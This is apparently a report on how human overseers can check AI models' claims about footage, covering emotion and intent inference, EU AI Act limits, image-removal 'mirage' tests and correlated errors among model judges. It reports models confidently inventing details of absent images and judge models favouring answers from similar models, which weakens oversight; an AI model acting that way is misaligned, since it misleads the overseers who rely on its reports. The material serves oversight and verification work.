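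The specificity of facial expressions is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. An overseer needs that figure to infer an emotion from a face. Suppose three in ten workers were stressed, and 22% of stressed workers made a typical stress expression. The overseer would still need to know how often unstressed workers made the same expression to estimate the chance that a worker making it was stressed.

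| Share of other workers who make the face | Chance that a worker who makes it is stressed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 65% |
| 15% | 39% |
| 22% | 30%, the same as before |

A calm face would be even less informative. In the first row, a worker who didn't make the expression would still have a 26% chance of being stressed.

Measures of emotion are open to doubt. Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that consistently identifies one emotion, so researchers mostly rely on what people report feeling or on what a situation should make them feel.

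### The case for more universal links

Other researchers read similar numbers very differently. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that had coded full expressions and found an average effect of only 0.13. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

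Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. An effect can be large for social psychology and still be far too small to judge one man by. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation.

The best evidence for shared expressions comes from much larger collections. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to find which expressions appear in which situations, such as weddings or sporting contests. The study analysed six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). The links between expressions and situations were 70% the same across 12 world regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its own expressions. However, the study linked expressions to situations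 rather than feelings, and people at a wedding don't all feel the same.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* deals more directly with feelings. Its researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 emotional videos, and asked them what they felt. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, but individuals varied a great deal. Averaging across people cancels out personal habits of expression, which an analyst can't do with only one man's face.

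She can at least compare his behaviour with how he usually acts. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of tennis players, found within-person correlations of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones between how strongly players felt and how strongly they showed it. Tennis players react openly and often, so a warehouse worker may be harder to read. Still, a change from his usual behaviour is probably better evidence than any single expression.

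The defenders have also given up the strictest version of the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found that five, including admiration, had no specific facial behaviour.

### The same face in another setting

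Cropping a photograph closely around a face removes much of what people use to judge the person's emotion. *Context Reconsidered* opens with a close-up of a woman who looks unhappy. The full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating her win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested the effect more systematically than a single, well-chosen photograph can. Professional actors posed in response to detailed scenarios, and one group of people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked. Only the facial configurations for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific. Another group rated the photographs, both alone and with the scenarios, and their readings changed with the scenario. Because the actors were performing, the results show how setting changes what viewers see, but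 not which reading is correct.

An overseer can compare judgements made with and without the surrounding scene. The analyst shows some colleagues only the crop of the worker and others the full scene, which includes a lorry waiting at the door. If only the second group calls him stressed, their judgement depends on the lorry, and she should check whether it was late and whether he was responsible for it.

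### Voice

The signs of emotion that one can point to in a voice are pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. A program can measure them between two timestamps, so even an overseer who can only read text can check a claim that a worker's pitch rose from 120 to 180 hertz.

The rise is as hard to interpret as a scowl. People speak louder and higher over noise, so the analyst should first check whether the forklift was passing. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and Cordaro as saying that no set of vocal cues matches every experience of an emotion.

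Words can also affect how a voice sounds to a listener. *EmoMM* (2026), a benchmark about conflicting and missing signals, had annotators label the sentiment of 2,000 clips from the transcript, the audio and the video separately. They labelled the whole set from one source before starting the next, so that a smile would be less likely to influence how they heard the voice. The analyst can likewise ask the model for three separate readings, because a single label would hide a disagreement between cheerful words and a flat voice.

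The audio still contains the words. A listener who doesn't speak the language could judge the tone alone, or the analyst could filter out the higher frequencies until the speech is unintelligible but its intonation remains.

### Moods that nobody has to feel

A photograph of a foggy lake can be gloomy although the lake feels nothing, and a cheerful composer can write sad music. The only standard for judging such moods is how far people agree, because there is no inner state for a viewer or listener to get wrong.

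Mood is easier to check than a person's feelings. The overseer can confirm the signs, such as grey light and an empty shore in a picture of a lake, or a slow tempo and a minor key in a piece of music. She can then ask people what mood they perceive. If six out of ten call the lake peaceful and four call it lonely, an accurate description should report both. A blind user would learn more from "most people would find this peaceful, but some would find it lonely" than from either word alone.

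A claim about agreement should also specify who agrees. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings for viewers in at least one of the countries or languages studied. Twelve had matching meanings in all six countries, but viewers in some countries read contemplation where others read doubt. Judgments of the mood of a scene or a song could easily vary as much.

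The overseer can also test whether a mood depends on one feature. If viewers still call the picture gloomy after she crops out the empty shore, the shore wasn't essential. For music, she can play the same passage faster or without the singer.

### What emotion benchmarks measure

Recent benchmarks for multimodal models differ in what counts as a right answer.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as right |
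|---|---|---|
| *MME-Emotion* (2025) | Eight tasks in 27 scenarios, with the possible labels listed in the prompt | Labels from existing public datasets |
| *EmoPrefer* (2025) | Choose the better of two descriptions of a person's emotion in a video | The description that people preferred |
| *EmoMM* | Judge sentiment when words, voice and picture conflict or one is missing | Annotators' labels |
| *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) | Generate videos that express a given emotion | The verdict of an automated judge, which the researchers checked against human labels |

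A high score on *EmoPrefer* or *EmoMM* would show that a model answers as annotators do. *MME-Emotion* uses whatever standard its source datasets used. Its prompts also list the possible labels, which makes the task easier than an overseer's, since the warehouse footage comes with no such list. The researchers include the labels because they consider current models too weak at open-ended emotion tasks.

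*EmoTrace-Bench* tests video generators, so its scores don't show how well a model reads emotion. But people labelled some of the videos to check the automated judge, and their labels give the clearest figures on agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What people judged | Pairs of people who agreed | Kappa |
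|---|---|---|
| The intended emotion | 85.7% | 0.65 |
| Its intensity | 77.9% | 0.50 |
| The ten kinds of cue | 80.8% | 0.60 |

The kappa of 0.65 implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on the emotion, so 85.7% is less impressive than it looks. People agreed slightly less on the cues than on the emotion, so an overseer who splits a label into cues still has to define each one. People agreed least on intensity, which is a good reason to distrust words such as "very" in a model's report.

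The benchmark's automated judge, a Gemini model, matched the reviewed human labels on 85% to 93% of judgements, depending on the type. When a Qwen model judged 224 other videos, its kappa with Gemini was 0.62 to 0.68, about the same as the kappa between people. So a model may be a reasonable substitute for a human viewer of such clips. The people in these videos were generated, so the benchmark can't show whether either model could tell what a real person feels.

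### The stressed worker, rewritten

The analyst replaces "a worker looks stressed" with claims that she can test separately.

This claim describes possible signs of emotion: "Between 2:14 and 2:18, a worker looked at his watch five times and twice held the back of his neck." The person checking it opens the clip and counts. She also picks ten other four-minute stretches of his shift at random and finds only three looks at the watch across all ten, so checking it this often is unusual for him. He might be worried, or he might be looking forward to going home.

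If a model writes "7 of 10 viewers would say he looks stressed" and no viewers were asked, the claim is a forecast. To test it, the checker shows the clip to ten colleagues, one at a time, and asks what state he seems to be in. She doesn't offer a list of answers, because Barrett and colleagues found much weaker agreement when people had to supply their own words than when they chose from a list. She decides beforehand that "tense" and "under pressure" will count as "stressed", but "tired" won't.

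Seven of the ten colleagues give an answer that counts as agreement. With so few viewers, the 95% interval for the share of all similar viewers who would agree runs from 35% to 93%, so even "most viewers" would be too strong. If 70 out of 100 had agreed, the interval would be 60% to 79%.

To verify the claim "The worker is stressed," a checker would have to ask him. His answer could be wrong too, since people aren't always aware of their emotions and he may not want his employer to know.

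| Version | What the analyst can check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Whether each one occurs at the stated time, and how unusual it is for him | Signs of calm that the model left out |
| Viewers | How many people give that label | An assumption that the viewers share |
| Feeling | Nothing in the recording; only his own account | A guess that sounds like an observation |

### What EU law prohibits and requires

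If the warehouse is in the European Union, the law may forbid using the model to judge the worker's feelings. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits selling such a system for that purpose. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes one of the Act's stated reasons, that the expression of emotions varies across cultures and situations and "even within a single individual".

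The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that inferring happiness from a smile counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile does not. The analyst's list of signs would therefore probably be allowed, but the claim "the worker is stressed" would not. She shouldn't assume that she can avoid the ban by asking a model how many viewers would call him stressed.

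The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. The law firm Freshfields notes that this data includes facial expressions, posture and typing patterns, and that the ban also covers inferring intentions. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover analysing the emotion in written text.

Working in safety doesn't necessarily bring the analyst within the exception. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the guidelines interpret the exception narrowly, and a system that detects burnout or depression at work remains banned. Monitoring workers for stress seems uncomfortably close to that.

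Other settings have looser rules. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre that tracks customers' emotions by voice, which the ban does not cover. The Act still classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which will bring further duties once the high-risk rules apply. Article 50 already requires organisations that use it to inform the people exposed to it.

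Fatigue and pain count as physical states, so detecting them isn't emotion recognition under the guidelines. For a safety report, the analyst can drop the question about stress and ask the model for timestamps of forklift drivers yawning or closing their eyes.

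## Judging what people in footage intend

The report includes the model's claim that a man meant to steal, with a start and an end time. The analyst plays the clip and sees the man take a small box from the rack, put it in his jacket pocket and walk out of the frame. She can confirm those actions, but not that he meant to steal, since he may have been taking a part to the packing bench.

The clip isn't enough to settle the claim, but it won't seem that way to most people who watch it. Viewers readily see purposes, even where there can't be any.

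### Purpose in moving triangles

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in terms of shapes, and nearly all the others described living things that acted on purpose.

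Telling people not to infer mental states doesn't stop them from doing it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, cite later work in which such films gave adults an impression of mental states even after they were told to avoid that kind of interpretation. So a delegated checker who promises to describe only what happened may still report a motive.

An overseer who has only a text description of the footage has to pay attention to its verbs. "He hid the box" and "he put the box in his pocket" could describe the same four seconds, but "hid" already includes the judgment about intent that she is trying to check.

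### What slow motion adds

The speed of the footage also affects how much purpose people see in it. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people real surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a fatal shooting. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely than those who saw it at normal speed to think that the gunman had acted intentionally rather than by reflex.

The researchers then used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 juries would have begun deliberations unanimous for conviction after seeing the normal video, and 150 after seeing it slowed down. The effect on a single viewer is smaller than that fourfold difference suggests. If jurors decide independently, these figures imply that about 76% of individual viewers would convict after the normal video and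 about 85% after the slowed one.

Slow motion seems to make an action look more intentional partly because viewers feel that the man had longer to think. When the researchers told participants how much time had really passed, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports that showing participants both speeds helped only a little. A helmet-to-helmet tackle from an American football game gave the same result as the shooting.

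Studies of referees disagree about whether experience protects against this. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion raised the odds of a more severe card for a foul. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in how elite officials rated intent. The second paper also describes an after-effect of watching slow motion for a while. Normal movement can then look up to 30% faster than it is, so a man taking a box at an ordinary pace might seem to be in a hurry.

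Stepping through frames was the right way to find out when the worker slipped, and it can show whether the box went into the pocket. To judge what someone intended, the analyst should play the clip at normal speed and write down her judgment before slowing it down.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

If we know what someone wants and what is around them, we can roughly predict what they will do, because people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. Baker and colleagues propose that observers infer goals by running this prediction backwards, which they call inverse planning:

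P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the goal explains the actions. The second, the prior, is how common the goal is in such a place before anyone acts.

To test this, they showed 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The film paused along the way, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot went around a solid wall, and people thought A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In others, the dot moved exactly the same way, but the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. People then thought B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

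An action's meaning depends on what else the person could have done. Pocketing a box is weak evidence of theft if a man's arms are full, and somewhat stronger evidence if he walks past an empty trolley, which a tight crop would leave out.

The version of the model that matched people best allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, and at 0.95 in a second experiment, in which another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the dot had been heading for earlier. The predictions of a version with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 and 0.57. Much of this success doesn't require inverse planning, though, since a simple rule that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96 and 0.91.

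Changes of goal also complicate the theft claim. The man might pocket the box meaning to deliver it, then decide at the gate to keep it. Footage of him driving away with it would show that he took it, but not what he intended at the rack.

All these correlations measure agreement with viewers, since a dot has no actual goal to check their judgments against. The researchers had also told people which goals were possible. Baker and colleagues point out that without strong prior knowledge, the problem of inferring a goal has no unique solution. The problem is harder with two people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to cases where one agent helps or obstructs another. A colleague who holds the door for the man with the box is helping a thief only if the man is one, so a mistake about the man's purpose leads to a mistake about the colleague's.

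### From a pocketed box to a thief

The analyst can put rough numbers on the claim. Suppose that 1% of the men who take a box from that rack mean to steal it. A thief would put the box in his pocket 60% of the time, and anyone else 5% of the time, perhaps to keep his hands free. The chance that a man who pockets a box means to steal it is then

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 11%

Pocketing the box is twelve times as likely for a thief as for anyone else, which is strong evidence by the standards of the loading dock's cues. Even so, the claim is probably false, because so few of the men are thieves to begin with. The answer changes a great deal with the prior:

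| Share of men at the rack who mean to steal | Chance that a man who pockets a box is one of them |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 75% |

Two honest people could watch the same clip and disagree about the man's guilt only because they started from different rows, and the clip doesn't show which row is right. A model's report that he "meant to steal" in effect relies on one of the rows without identifying it, so the overseer should ask the model which row it used and why.

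Outside records could help, but the analyst still has to choose which group to count. Thefts might be rare across the whole site but common at this rack since a new product arrived. If she counts only temporary workers, or only men who have had a warning, she may get a higher rate of theft, but she is then judging the man in the footage largely by what other people did or by his own past. That may be a sensible way to decide where to put a camera, but it seems a poor basis for accusing someone.

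The 5% figure is also a guess. If workers at this site carry small parts in their pockets half the time, the evidence is almost worthless and the 11% falls to 1.2%.

The model also had ten hours of footage to choose from. If honest workers took 400 boxes from the rack in that time and put 5% of them in their pockets, there would be 20 innocent clips much like this one. A model looking for suspicious behaviour would find something to report on most days, even if nobody stole anything.

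### How well models read intentions and lies

Published tests give little reason to trust a model's reading of a stranger's purpose. Many measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), which surveys such tests, reports that vision-language models did worse than people on MoMentS, a set of questions about characters in short films. Films are also easier to interpret than warehouse footage, because a writer has decided what the characters want and usually intends the audience to find out.

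Some tests give away part of the answer in words. *CoMMET* (2026) pairs pictures with stories, one of which states that a character saw a blue robot and changed his mind. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) criticises earlier video tests, including MMToM-QA (2024), for supplying details such as each person's task. A model that does well with that help may do badly with footage alone. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) removes the descriptions and uses first-person video. It warns that models tend to answer questions about mental states without any basis in the input, and reports better results after adjusting the models' internal processing.

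Deceit is the intention with the clearest numbers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested models on two sets of clips, about half of them lies. One set has 121 clips from real trials, labelled by the verdict. The other has 320 clips of people describing someone they like or dislike, after the set's creators told them to lie or tell the truth.

| System | What it received | Trial clips | Instructed lies |
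|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Video | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript, plus labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| Small network trained on such clips | Video | 82.1% | 54.1% |

The two vision-language models were guessing. People aren't much better, at about 54% according to an older review that Miah and colleagues cite.

The 80% scores on the trial clips need careful interpretation. Clips were labelled deceptive if the verdict was guilty, so an innocent person's honest testimony would count as deceptive if the jury got it wrong. A program could also score well by learning what persuades juries, or by recognising a speaker who appears in several clips. In the second set, the researchers knew who was lying because they had assigned the lies, and both systems scored close to chance. The best score on that set, 67.9%, came from a language model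 trained on the transcripts, so what people said was more useful for detecting lies than how they looked.

The models' descriptions were unreliable too. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one witness as composed, with "minimal hand gestures", but human annotators had recorded complex hand movements and repeated nods. Miah and colleagues partly blame sparse sampling, since the recommended setting for that model is 16 frames per video. If a model describes someone as showing no sign of nerves, the signs may have occurred between the sampled frames.

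A cited reason can also be accurate and still mislead. The language model LLaMA 3.1 labeled 16 of the instructed clips deceptive because the speaker was vague, but 11 of those speakers were telling the truth. An overseer could have found the vague phrases in the transcript and still been wrong about most of the speakers. Newer models probably see gestures better than these older ones, but people see gestures well and still detect lies only slightly more often than chance.

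### Theft alarms in shops

The French company Veesion makes software that connects to a shop's existing cameras and looks for gestures such as putting goods in a bag or pocket. When it detects one, staff receive a short clip and decide what to do. Veesion has equipped 2,000 to 3,000 shops in France, according to The News International's *French supermarkets deploy AI to catch shoplifters as privacy debate looms*. A supermarket manager near Paris said an alert might turn out to be "an ambiguous gesture".

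Reporters in Indiana tested Veesion's system at a petrol station by putting a bag of crisps in a backpack. The manager's phone received an alert almost at once, according to WRTV's *Indianapolis businesses using AI software to ID shoplifters*. The system had detected the gesture correctly, but anyone who concluded from the alert that the reporters intended to steal would have been wrong. Veesion's head of sales says that a person has to watch the video before anyone acts on it.

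Concealing goods is better evidence of theft in a shop than in a warehouse, because honest shoppers have less reason to do it. Suppose only 0.5% of honest shoppers put something in their own bag before paying. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that a shopper who does so is stealing rises from 11% to 55%, which is still only slightly more likely than not. But the shop can also wait a few minutes to see whether the shopper pays.

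Evidence that the software reduces theft is thin. Biznis Kurir's *AI kamere protiv lopova u prodavnicama* reports that one French shop owner says he lost nearly 60,000 euros in his first year without it and that his losses have since halved. He may have changed other things too, and thieves may have gone elsewhere. His figures also don't include how many honest customers the software flagged.

French law has tended to limit such systems to visible events. For the 2024 Olympics, a temporary law let police and transport security use software that looked for eight kinds of event, including an abandoned object, a fire and a person on the ground after a fall. Midy's (2026) report to the French National Assembly, *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants*, lists all eight, and none is an intention. Even the data-protection authority CNIL's example of a "suspicious event",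 a person jumping over a metro barrier, is something a camera can record. An alert couldn't by itself justify a decision about anybody.

Shops don't yet have a specific law authorising such software, and CNIL's position is that cameras like theirs may not run it without one. Midy reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee rewrote a bill on the subject as a trial limited to preventing theft. The same month, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held in its *Nice* ruling that existing law doesn't allow automatic analysis of public CCTV either. In a workplace such as the warehouse, the EU ban on inferring emotions may also apply, since it covers intentions inferred from biometric data.

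### Reporting the action instead

An overseer can handle a claim about purpose in four steps.

1. **Reduce it to actions.** Ask the model for each movement with a timestamp, in words that would be equally true of an innocent man. Include the minute before, in case he showed the box to a supervisor.
2. **Ask for at least two rival goals** that would explain the same actions. Reject any that nobody at the site would find plausible, because a model can make its first answer look good by offering silly alternatives.
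3. **Ask what would separate them.** This should be later footage or a record, and the model should say what each goal predicts before anyone looks.
4. **Look for it.** If nothing separates the goals, report the action and leave the purpose out.

An overseer with only text can do the first three herself. For the man with the box, the model's answers might look like this:

| Possible goal | What should follow | Where to look |
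|---|---|---|
| To steal the box | It never reaches the packing bench, and stock is one short | Stock count, footage from the gate |
| To fill an order | An order for that part, and a parcel containing it | Order records |
| To keep his hands free | He takes it out again within minutes | Later footage from this camera |

The order records are the quickest to check. Suppose that 90% of honest removals match an order, and 5% of thefts do by coincidence. If the analyst finds a matching order, the chance that the man meant to steal drops from 11% to below 1%. If she finds none, it rises to about 54%.

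She finds no order that matches the box. That is a good reason to ask the man and his supervisor about it, but 54% would be a weak basis for an accusation even if her guesses were accurate. In her report, she writes that he took a small box from the rack, put it in his jacket pocket and left the frame, and that no order matches it. She gives the times and doesn't use the word "steal".

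## Comparing independent models and sensors

The analyst still relies partly on the model for some of the ten claims. She has no box for the loading dock's layout, and she has watched only 70 minutes of the ten hours behind the forklift count. When a claim can't be split any further, she can try to corroborate it with a second model, another sensor or a written record. But first she should check that the model used the footage at all, because that takes only a few minutes.

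### Taking the picture away

*Mirage*, a 2026 paper by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. (It is unrelated to the earlier paper of that name on detecting synthetic images.) On average, the models confidently described invented details of the missing picture, such as licence plates and expiry dates, more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmark software often adds, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage.

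An answer based on a mirage can still be correct. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions. So neither a correct answer nor a detailed description shows that a model used an image. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), even when the image is attached, the output alone doesn't show whether the model used it, so the paper compares that output with the model's answer when there is no image.

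To test how much the model can answer without looking, the analyst can ask her question again in a new conversation with no file attached. She shouldn't mention that the file is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, so a test with that warning would underestimate what the model can answer without the file.

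Replacing the picture is a harder test than removing it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked each question with four different inputs.

| Input | Warehouse example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The right image | The frame with the crates | Gives the answer to compare with the others |
| A blank image | A black frame | Whether the model notices that there is nothing to see |
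| A wrong image of another kind | A chest X-ray | Whether it notices an obvious mismatch |
| A wrong image of the same kind | The same camera on a quiet Sunday | Whether the answer depends on this particular picture |

Before further training, the ten models tested gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. Training them to decline such questions cut this to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one. The trained models also declined some questions about the right image. One model did so 3.5% to 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

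To check the crate count, the analyst sends a Sunday frame in which she has counted 12 crates. If the model reports 45 again, its first count probably didn't come from the picture. If it reports about 12, it can count crates in this kind of picture, although 45 may still be wrong. The swap only works if the right answer changes substantially, so she would learn little from a frame with 44 crates. To check the claim that the footage is authentic, she could send a clip she knows is synthetic.

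Swapping the picture tests all of it, whereas covering a cited region, as with the unsafe stack, tests only one part. If the claim stays the same after the swap, it may still be true, but the analyst no longer has any reason to treat it as an observation.

### When a model misses an edit

A more precise test changes a single detail in the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines this test for models that judge other models' reasoning. The judge receives an image and some reasoning with one false visual detail, such as the wrong height for a bar in a chart. The researchers edit the image to make that detail true, and a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after these edits, minus the share that change when the researchers re-save the image without altering its content.

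A low score can mean that the judge ignores the image or that it misreads the edited version. Suppose a judge correctly reads a bar as 40 and rejects reasoning that gives it as 60. If the judge still reads 40 after the edit makes the bar taller, it will reject the reasoning again, as a judge that ignored the image might.

To distinguish the two, Khanbayov and Kurban add a test on the unedited image. The judge scores two versions of the reasoning, one correct and one with a visual error, and the detection rate is how often it scores the correct one higher. The wording gives no clue to which is correct, so a judge that ignores the image should do no better than 50%. Under their assumptions, the two tests together show how much less often the judge reads the detail correctly after the edit:

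missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − share of verdicts changed by re-saving

In their clearest example, Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of 0 on 22 science questions but detected the error in the unedited image every time. Re-saving an image never changed its verdict, so by this formula it missed every edit, although it was plainly reading the images. Across nine judges and four question sets, 6 of the 36 combinations had a grounding score below 0.20 and a detection rate above 50%. In those six cases, an auditor who looked only at the grounding score might have rejected a usable judge.

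The formula assumes that the one detail is the only part of the image that affects a verdict. The researchers also found that, on the science questions, a judge's score could change by too little to alter its yes-or-no verdict. Some of the edits Llama seemed to miss may therefore have changed its score. Missed edits still matter to an overseer who suspects forgery, because forging a picture involves editing it.

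The study also supports swapping in a different image instead of blanking the original. Its four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it was the wrong image, so their verdicts depended partly on whether there was an image at all.

Before rejecting a second model for missing an edit, the analyst can test whether it uses the frames at all. She writes 20 pairs of descriptions of unedited frames, where the two descriptions in each pair differ only in one detail she has confirmed, and asks the model to pick the correct one. A model that ignored the frames would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

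### What agreement is worth

Suppose three models each judge 80% of yes-or-no claims correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the models always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model. The middle row of the table assumes that the models share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5.

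| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

When all three models agree, the analyst can't tell from the answers alone which row applies. Their agreement would be excellent evidence if the first row applies, but no more evidence than a single model's answer if the last row does.

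A common formula converts *n* answers whose errors have correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine answers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent answers. More answers would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never reach 2 at that correlation.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both missed a question with four options, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

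*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen). A second model that approves a report may therefore be repeating the first one's mistakes.

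Those studies used text questions. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 open VLMs from eight families on questions about images. The correlation in whether two models answered correctly averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud estimated from these correlations that the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters, and the formula above gives 1.8 even with the lower correlation. A vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, barely above the best single model's 86.3%, and on another benchmark it scored slightly below the best model.

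Choosing models from different families therefore helps only a little. At Bugaud's averages, three models from one family count as 1.3 independent votes, and three from different families count as 1.5.

A vote can also be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On the questions that models missed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For VLMs, *Diversity Matters* (2026) reports that voting tended to help more when the models' predictions depended less on one another. This relationship weakened or reversed on a set of hard maths problems, where average accuracy was about 30% and the models may often have been guessing.

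The analyst can measure the correlation on her own footage if she has a set of claims she has already checked. Suppose two models each got 20 of 100 wrong. Independent errors would overlap on about four claims. If they overlap on 12, the correlation is

(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

If she has no such set, it's safer to treat agreement as slightly better evidence than one model's answer. Disagreement is more useful, because two models that contradict each other can't both be right.

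### Nine descriptions of one picture

Chen and colleagues, whose study of blind people's workarounds came up in the first section, tested whether such disagreements help people find errors. They gave 15 blind or low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult pictures and asked them to point out anything unreliable. Some pictures came with a single description. Others came with a list of nine, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others came with a single text that combined the nine descriptions and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

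| | One description | List of nine | Combined, with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims identified per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Total incorrect claims caught | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Total speculative claims caught | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Total false alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version as with a single description. False alarms also made up a smaller share of the claims they flagged as incorrect or speculative, at 13% compared with 22%.

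The 4.9 figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and therefore more mistakes to find. The researchers also chose pictures likely to make the models disagree. Participants relied on inconsistency for 94% of what they flagged in the combined version, so they would probably have missed an error that appeared in all nine descriptions. Some also distrusted details for the wrong reason. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some models had mentioned it, even though omitting a detail doesn't contradict it.

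An overseer who has only text can use this method on a report about any input. She should ask each model for its own description before showing it any others, then note which details conflict and which are only missing from some descriptions.

### Debate before a text-only judge

When two models disagree, an overseer can have them argue. Adhikari and Lapata tried this with four VLMs of 7 billion parameters on questions about perception, maths and college subjects. In each debate, two models defended the answers they had given for two rounds. The judge, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, read the arguments and each model's description of the image. In a variant called consultancy, the judge questioned one model alone.

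The table covers only disputed questions. The baseline row shows how often the model's own answer was right, and the other rows show how often the judge's answer was right.

| Share of right answers | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo-D | Molmo-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.0% | 45.2% | 37.7% | 30.7% |
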